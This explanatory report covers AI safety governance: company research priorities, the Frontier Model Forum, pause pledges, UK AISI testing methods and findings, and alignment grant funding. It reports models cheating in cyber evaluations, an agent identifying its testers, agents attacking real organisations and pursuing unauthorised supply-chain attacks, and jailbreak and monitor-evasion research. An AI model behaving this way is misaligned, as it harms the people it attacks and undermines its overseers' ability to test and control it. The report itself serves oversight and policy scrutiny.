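Published papers give a broader picture of what companies study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, the researchers classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They credited each institution by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four gave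 OpenAI credit for half a paper.

Company safety research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. To see who was studying the risks of models in use, Strauss and colleagues searched the generative AI papers for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and similar topics. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Both groups therefore neglected these risks, but their counts give different shares for different topics:

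| Topic | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|
| False answers and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to false answers as universities did, and a third as large a share to misinformation. This is roughly what one would expect from their commercial incentives, since false answers annoy paying customers and misinformation mostly harms other people, although medicine fits less well because hospitals are customers too. Universities did no better than companies on persuasion and flattery, so hiring researchers outside companies does not fill every gap. Strauss and colleagues think one reason is that outside researchers lack data. Companies hold the records of how people use their models and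 what goes wrong, and they have legal and commercial reasons not to share them.

Counting papers is a crude measure of research. Companies keep some of their work private, Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Citation counts are also unreliable. The sample seems to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, while the OpenAI papers it includes have fewer than 18,000 in total. The sample also ends in March 2025, and safety research has grown quickly since then.

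### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies also share some safety work, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum is a non-profit, but its members fund it and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale and must have a record of safety work, according to its *Annual Report* (2025).

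In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models (*FMF Information-Sharing*). A company that learns of a new jailbreak can then warn its rivals before someone uses it on their models. Outsiders can't judge how well this works because the Forum has published very little about how the exchange operates (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

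The Frontier Model Forum has been more open about a method for rating jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. Assessors score what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Without a common scale, two companies could rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on minor ones. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum does not yet know whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

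The Forum also pays outside researchers through its AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. By comparison, OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI risks as one of its main purposes.

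The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so a body whose board represents AI companies now manages money for independent research on the kind of models those companies make.

The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced grants totalling more than $5 million to 11 recipients, about a year after asking for proposals. The recipients included Apollo Research, to work on detecting scheming agents, and Morgan State University, to compare how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls the review of more than 100 proposals "rigorous" but does not name the reviewers. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles.

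Some of the grants have produced tools that others can use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the research group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with support from the fund. The test assesses whether models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses.

### How competition law gets in the way

Felstead argues that competing AI companies could cooperate much more by testing one another's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, pooling computing power, or agreeing to stop development if a model crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

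American competition law makes some of these plans risky because it restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition. A joint pause is especially risky because companies that agree to hold back their models leave customers with less choice, as a cartel does to raise prices. Even exchanging safety information could reveal a company's business plans to its rivals.

The law allows some cooperation between competitors. In joint guidelines that applied until 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accepted that competitors sometimes need to work together and that customers can benefit. Felstead argues that the fear of an investigation may deter companies even when they have done nothing wrong. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. The Forum and the 2025 pilot show that this fear has not prevented all cooperation,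 but it is hard to know how much research it has prevented, since companies have little reason to announce projects that their lawyers stopped.

Felstead proposes two remedies. Congress could pass a law protecting specified kinds of safety cooperation, modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. Regulators could also publish guidance under their existing powers. Guidance would probably be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. Either remedy would remove one reason for companies not to cooperate, without requiring them to do so.

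### Promises to pause

The legal question has become more important because companies have made their promises to pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks from more capable models. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

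Competitive pressure is a reason for Anthropic's change, but the change also releases the company from its promise in a close race, when the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause if their competitors, including those in China, stopped too. None has promised to pause first, and their proposals don't specify what would start a pause or who would decide when it ended.

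The Future of Life Institute grades companies on more than their promises. For its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Using public documents and the survey, the experts each chose how to weight the indicators and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

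These grades are better evidence of what companies disclose and promise than of how safe their models are. The institute cannot check most companies' claims, and a company that does good work without publishing it will score badly. The choice of experts also matters, because several of them already had serious concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral objected that the method penalises models like its own, which businesses can download and fit with their own safety controls.

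In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

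This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a product, but weaker evidence that a company will stop before anything goes wrong, because both training pauses followed incidents. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to continue, and had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

The voluntary White House accord may add some outside scrutiny. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could in principle catch a company that breaks its own safety policy. But the accord has no legal force, and a company audited against its own policy can avoid a breach by changing the policy first.

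## How government testing institutes work and what they have found

AISI looks for many of the same dangers as AI companies' own testers, but it answers to ministers rather than company executives. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The companies' early involvement may help explain how the institute could begin work without any power over them.

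### A laboratory inside a ministry

AISI is a directorate, so it is legally part of its department, and ministers can change its job without passing a law. Kyle gave the institute its present name by announcing it in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

AISI can't block a model, fine a developer or order it to repair a fault, whereas a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer shows that it is safe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that even giving AISI the right to see models would take legislation. This lack of power may make companies more open, since AISI can't penalise a developer that tells it about a fault. But developers can also ignore what AISI finds.

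Parliament can question ministers about the institute and ask to meet its staff. In September 2026 a select committee complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, about its request in July to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI had taken almost two months to reply and then offered a date when members would be away, according to the letter. Other correspondence from UK Parliament that month includes a question to the government about whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

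### From choosing a risk to reporting a weakness

AISI first chooses which dangers to study. In his 2025 speech, Kyle kept the loss of human control over AI on the list, although he removed "safety" from the institute's name. For cyberattacks, AISI can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the government cyber-defence agency that handles real attacks on British organisations.

Staff then build a test. The quickest kind is a set of several hundred questions with a program to score the answers. Such a test can show that a model knows a lot of biology, but not that it could guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. AISI therefore also sets long practical tasks for agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. To test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, it builds ranges, which are simulated computer networks for them to attack. AISI runs tests on Inspect,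 software it wrote and released publicly in 2024.

A single attempt says little about a model, because the model may succeed once and fail the next time. The number of attempts that a tester needs is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the model's true success rate and *d* is the margin of error the tester will accept, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a margin of ten percentage points, a task that the model completes half the time needs about 96 attempts, while one it completes 5 per cent of the time needs about 18. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that saves computing power in a similar way. It stops each test once the results are precise or stable enough and keeps running the rest.

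Testers also have to decide how much computing power the model may use on each attempt. AISI found that raising this limit changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model on the same task and reach different conclusions because one set a lower limit.

After the attempts, staff examine the records of what the model did, because models cheat. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look may get the same score as one that solved the task. Some records are too long to read in full, so AISI has built a tool, Transect, that points staff to the parts worth reading and helps them check their interpretation.

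A model may also work out who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system, and tried to hide who was running it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is a problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model that recognises a government tester might behave better than it would for a customer.

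When AISI finds a weakness, it can tell the developer before the public hears of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, and that the company responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that one trick. This is the company's own account, but it is fairly good evidence that a public tester found something the company had missed and that the company acted on it.

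AISI also briefs ministers, partly through staff who also work for them. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to The Star. Holding both posts let her take the institute's findings directly to the prime minister, but made it harder to distinguish AISI's scientific advice from the government's political advice.

The AI Security Institute publishes some of its results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests in December 2025. The institute deliberately left out policy recommendations.

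### Research beyond testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also studies safeguards, because a test can show that a safeguard fails without showing how to build a better one. For example, some developers of biological models leave dangerous data out of the training set in the hope that the model won't learn dangerous abilities. In October 2026, AISI reported that this selectively removed such abilities from protein models that anyone can download, but that the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. A company that sells access to a closed model can control further training, but nobody can control it once a model has been downloaded.

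AISI also tries to get past the monitors that companies use to watch AI agents on their own systems. Monitors such as OpenAI's, which reads the records of its internal coding agents, need this kind of outside test because a company's own staff may share the blind spots of the colleagues who built them. AISI has released ControlArena, a software library that other researchers can use to run similar experiments.

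Much of this work is useful to people who never deal with AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. The software is close to a textbook public good. It also makes evaluations easier to repeat, because groups that use it can exchange tests without rewriting them.

### Institutes in other countries

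Other governments have set up bodies with similar names but different jobs. The table describes each body as it was originally set up, except that the American entry uses the current name.

| Place | Body and host | Main task | Power over developers | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Testing models and dealing with industry | None; testing is voluntary | Tests and helps to write standards |
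| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Regulates, and can test |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry ministry | Research on the risks of advanced AI | None | Funds research and tests |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute, in a government IT agency | Methods and guidance for evaluation | None | Writes guidance and develops tests |
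| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing and trustworthy AI | None | Researches and tests |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute, in a state electronics research institute | Evaluating risks and researching safety | None of its own | Researches and tests |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Monitoring and testing AI, and advising government | None of its own | Tests and advises |
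| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes | Coordinating research and representing China abroad | None | Its members research and test |

The AI Office is the only one of the eight bodies that can punish a developer. This gives it a way to get information that a company would prefer to withhold, but it also gives the company a reason to consult its lawyers before answering. To get information, the other seven have to be useful to companies, or at least avoid causing them too much trouble.

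### Attacks on simulated networks

One of AISI's ranges simulates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking for a way in to taking over the whole network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three out of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six out of ten in May.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to measure how reliably it does it. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The apparent improvement in May is also uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

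The conditions were also easier than those a criminal would face. AISI gave the model explicit instructions and access to the system, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. But the model did better with more computing power, so the April result may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

Anthropic had already announced the model's hacking skills. AISI provided a second opinion from a body that was not selling the model, which was useful because some experts doubted the early claims. The Record reported that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and others warned against overstating the immediate threat, and noted that earlier AI tools had prompted similar alarms.

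On 15 April, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), cited AISI's evaluation in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders. They warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise, and asked company boards to make cybersecurity a priority. It is hard to establish whether the boards acted on the letter. Other researchers could not easily check AISI's result, since they would have needed both the model and AISI's simulated network.

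AISI has also measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without human help, where length is the time a person would need. This length was doubling every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. With a doubling time of eight months, the length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, compared with about 5.3-fold at five months.

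This trend is more useful than any single score because AISI can run the same tests on models from different companies over several years. A company could do the same, but would normally have early access only to its own models. But the estimate comes from a narrow set of cyber tasks, and tests become less informative as models get better at solving them. GPT-6.2 Astra has already solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

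### How long safeguards hold out

AISI also measures how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks in two generations of models, using requests related to biological misuse. They needed minutes for the earlier generation and several hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

This is encouraging, but it applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. The AI Security Institute found that protection varied greatly with the developer, the kind of harmful request and whether people could download the model. Its testers eventually found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. They caution that a model may agree to a dangerous request but give a wrong answer, or one that a beginner can't follow.

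The time an expert needs to break a safeguard may also be a poor guide to the time an attacker will need later. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods spread, attackers may need only computing power to break a safeguard that now takes an expert several hours.

Each developer presumably knew a good deal about its own safeguards already, but could not easily compare them with its rivals'. AISI's tests provided that comparison. The public version refers to models only by letter, so customers can't use it to avoid a model with weaker safeguards. Anonymity may be one of the companies' conditions for cooperating.

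### When the agents left the test

In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour that might lead to a loss of control (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The abilities such behaviour would require were improving but had appeared only in controlled experiments.

An incident in the summer of 2026 contradicted that finding less than a year later. During what should have been a routine cyber test, AI agents took what the AI Security Institute (AISI) called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI discovered the incident itself and disclosed it. In October it published changes to the security of its tests, and an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Such attacks tamper with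 software or services that other people rely on, so the harm can spread far beyond the first target.

The incident showed that Mythos 5 could pursue a harmful course outside its task, which a better-sealed test might never have revealed. It also showed that a government laboratory can expose the public to the danger it is studying. AISI already knew that containment was difficult, since in March it had published a test of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Repeating dangerous tests in more laboratories therefore adds risk as well as financial cost.

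AISI then examined similar behaviour in a simulation, where an attack could not hurt anyone. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

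A more than fourfold rise in the rate between models is a warning that models do not become more restrained as they become more capable. The rate does not predict how often customers will see such an attack, because they use the model with its safeguards on and mostly for other things. OpenAI released the model anyway, with restrictions on its cyber abilities that it had already been planning. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found a similar fault, but there is no public evidence that AISI's result influenced the decision. An outside researcher could not have repeated AISI's test, because only OpenAI could switch off the classifiers.

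### Experiments on persuasion

AISI's studies of persuasion are easier for outsiders to examine. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* by Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. It measured how far conversations with AI models changed people's political opinions, using almost 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 issues.

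Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more so. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. If a model moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 per cent increase would raise that to about 12. The models persuaded people mainly by filling their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

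These results are useful to governments because they point to a different danger from the one many people feared. A campaign could train a smaller model to persuade, without needing the largest model or a file on every voter. However, the experiments probably overstate the effect in ordinary life, because the participants had agreed to have the conversation, while most voters can close the window.

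In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026) reported that AI systems were better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The paper was a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed.

Public money seems to have filled a gap in research on persuasion. Strauss and colleagues had found very few papers on it from either companies or universities. A company that discovered how to make its chatbot more persuasive would also have little reason to publish the method's effect on accuracy. It is less clear whether the studies have changed any company's product or any country's election rules.

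### Open models and the American centre's reports

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Companies have a commercial interest in the result, and might want the gap to look large or small depending on whether they sell a closed model or give an open one away. AISI's latest figure, a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, came from tests of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its earlier trends report put the gap at about four to eight months across a wider range of abilities, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

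AISI's earlier cyber figures show that the gap has shrunk, but these two figures don't, because they measure different things. Other researchers can check at least the open-model half of the comparison, since anyone with enough computing power can download and run those models. The lag is measured from the closed model's public release, but companies often use a model internally before then, so open models are further behind the best systems in existence than the figure suggests.

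The American centre also published test results before its reports stopped. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it worked with AISI to evaluate an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. It later tested Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

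A centre that also has to promote American technology has an interest in that result, so independent confirmation matters more than usual. DeepSeek's models are open, so other researchers can test them without permission. In July 2026 the American centre and AISI also reported jointly on Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, and found it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills. British involvement makes it harder for one government to choose the test that suits it, though it doesn't remove every political interest.

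### The letter of November 2026

AISI's most prominent warning so far drew on its own tests and on figures from companies. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to the Prime Minister about the growing use of AI to develop more AI. Downing Street published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the directors thought this use of AI could speed up technical progress considerably as early as 2027.

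Some of their evidence came from Anthropic. In August, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of the research. Anthropic had not seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself.

OpenAI's figures were consistent with this. At the start of the year, the AI agents managed by its average researcher did about half an eight-hour day's work each day. By the autumn, they did almost six eight-hour days' work. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the researchers were paid, excluding shares.

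The directors worried about what happens when AI produces more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to use other AI systems to check the work. If those systems missed a fault, it could affect how the next model was trained, and that model might help to check the one after it. This could happen well before AI can build its successor without human help. Governments might also find out late, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

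De Zoete and Burnikell believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee and control it. They did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous experimental results. They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the companies' internal assessments.

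That last admission limits what the letter can prove. An agent may work for six "days" on code that a researcher then throws away, and Anthropic has acknowledged using its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. AISI's independent evidence is stronger on how fast models' cyber skills are growing than on how much research they now do. On automated research, AISI brought together figures from competing companies, explained the danger to a prime minister and stated the doubts. The letter is now public, so readers can check its reasoning but not most of the companies' numbers.

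Burnham acted on the warning within a day. According to 10 Downing Street, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement under which people keep control of AI systems and independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. A cyberattack the week before was probably also a cause. It had forced part of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI.

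AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that AI laboratories were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

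## How public and pooled grants reach outside researchers

AISI's largest grant programme for outside researchers is the Alignment Project, the pooled fund that opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. It announced its first 60 projects in February 2026.

### Where the money came from

As part of the backing, Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government, and Anthropic offered computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The initial public backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

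In February 2026 the fund grew by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several private funders joined at the same time, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The announcements give no amounts for these partners, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers.

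The technology news site DIGIT called the sum "a rounding error" compared with the trillions going into AI development, and asked how seriously the companies and the government took the project. The fund is tiny next to the industry, but whether it is too small for the research on offer depends on how many good proposals AISI had to turn away.

### From 800 proposals to 60 grants

AISI's *Our priority research areas* asked for research on how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and on how to build a system that doesn't try. AISI broke these two questions into smaller ones for particular disciplines, because it hoped to attract mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists who had never worked on AI safety.

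Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, usually for between £50,000 and £1 million. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most PhD students. Companies could receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the business.

Applicants first sent a short outline. AISI researchers called research sponsors judged whether it was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could do the work. A proposal had to pass all five tests. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks with a sponsor, who helped improve its methods and budget. A separate panel assessed the finished proposal, and a selection board made the final decision. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might favour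 proposals they had helped to write.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | Over 800 | 100% |
| Reached the shortlist | 101 | About 12.6% |
| Won funding | 60 | About 7.5% |

The first stage of selection rejected the largest share of applicants and was probably the quickest. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI scheduled the first-stage results for a week later. If it kept to that schedule, its staff judged more than 110 outlines a day. Of the teams that reached the shortlist, 59 per cent were successful.

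The fund was open to applicants worldwide. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but the winning projects were in only eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Requiring a strong research record may have favoured countries with well-established universities.

Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote on social media that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. This is better evidence of a shortage than his remark at the launch that alignment was under-resourced, because he could point to particular proposals that reviewers liked and AISI could not afford. But he was still asking for donations, and some of the unfunded teams may have found money elsewhere.

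By his figures, 100 projects would have cost around £30 million, or £300,000 each. The fund reached £27 million but supported only 60 projects, an average of £450,000. Perhaps the successful projects were larger than the rest, or the £27 million includes non-cash support. If it includes all £5 million of the Amazon credits, the remaining £22 million comes to about £367,000 a project.

The first round seems to have used up the whole £27 million fund, so a second would probably have needed new money. In February, AISI described the £27 million as the total available and promised a second round, which could suggest that it was holding some back. But by August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. OpenAI had also said that its contribution was for projects in the current round.

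### Whether donors choose the projects

AISI ran the selection, but each funder could also review and score applications by its own criteria, according to AISI's *How to apply*. A company could therefore have refused to fund a project that AISI's panel liked, although another funder might still have paid for it. AISI has not said in its announcements whether any company did this.

OpenAI says that it did not influence the process. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says that its grant paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. The dates fit this account, since full proposals were due by 15 October 2025 and OpenAI announced its gift four months later. The £5.6 million gift would pay for about 12 projects at the average award. If approved projects were waiting for funding, the gift probably led to research that the fund could not otherwise have supported.

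The outside experts who guide the fund's general direction include Zico Kolter of OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Its announcement does not suggest that Bengio helped choose the winners, but it also does not explain how AISI dealt with the connection. A fund that seeks advice from leading researchers and also supports their work will often have this problem. It could reduce suspicion by publishing who withdrew from which decision.

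### What the researchers are studying

LawZero is using its grant to develop Scientist AI, which it hopes will be safer by design than today's systems. Current models learn from large amounts of text in which facts, opinions and lies look much the same. Scientist AI keeps track of where a statement came from and how much to trust it. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible. It should answer questions without pursuing aims of its own, which would give it less reason to deceive anyone.

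The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory, which a developer can control in an AI agent but an employer can't control in a person. For example, an agent that forgot each conversation might find it harder to carry out a harmful plan over several days, but it would also be less useful for long tasks. Bergemann and Morris want to work out when such trade-offs are worth making.

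Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. Developers train a model with an optimiser, a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. Many different sets of numbers, or solutions, can give good answers, and developers can't easily predict which one training will produce. Two models might pass the same tests but behave differently in a new situation. The Stanford method makes the outcome follow a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely each kind of solution is. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether the method still works on larger models and whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions.

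Stanford's management science and engineering department reports that one of its professors, Ben Van Roy, has a more theoretical grant to develop a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system.

Companies have weak commercial reasons to fund exploratory projects like these, since none would obviously improve next year's chatbot. OpenAI similarly says that AI laboratories have an advantage in research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds. It also wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. However, AISI picked the first three projects to show the fund's range, so they may not be typical of all 60.

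### How the grants work after the award

AISI pays monthly in arrears, so researchers spend the money first and then claim it back. A team with £450,000 for 18 months would spend about £25,000 a month and send AISI a progress report with each claim. A university can easily cover a month's salaries, but a new non-profit may not have the savings to do so. In exceptional cases, AISI will make one payment in advance. The grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries, software and a share of office costs, but not lobbying or equipment mainly for use after the project ends.

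The research sponsor usually holds a monthly call with the team. An economist new to AI can use it to ask whether an idea has already failed or whether a model behaves as the theory assumes. Some teams also receive computing credits.

AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI was paying directly. This is long enough to test an idea, but a PhD often takes four years. The fund will pay a student only for work on the project, so the university has to find the rest of the student's funding. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends.

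Teams can deliver papers, software, experiments or prototypes. They own what they invent, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on. This could help a good safety method spread, including to the companies that paid into the fund. AISI decides on publication limits case by case and has not promised that every result will be public. Projects with venture capital may have to protect commercial information.

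When a project ends, the team writes a report, and the Alignment Project's own staff check whether the team delivered what it promised. This can catch a team that did not do the work, but it is a weak test of whether the fund chose well, because the staff are judging a programme they run. No independent assessment of the results appears to have been published by late 2026. It may be too early for one, since a two-year project that started in early 2026 would not finish until 2028.

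A useful assessment could compare the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out. If both groups later produced equally good research, the money may have made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect because reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals, but it would be more informative than counting the winners' papers.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, AISI and the government said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, the project's website said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grants.

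One possible reason is that the first round had used all the money. Another is that the people who ran it were leaving. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of AISI's alignment team were joining researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up, to form a non-profit called Sequent. Irving became chief scientist of the non-profit, since renamed Resolution. The departing AISI researchers had reviewed the applications, so losing them would have made another round harder to run. AISI has not confirmed either explanation.

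Resolution soon raised $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That is about £120 million at the exchange rate used for OpenAI's gift, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project fund. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, estimates that the funder spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

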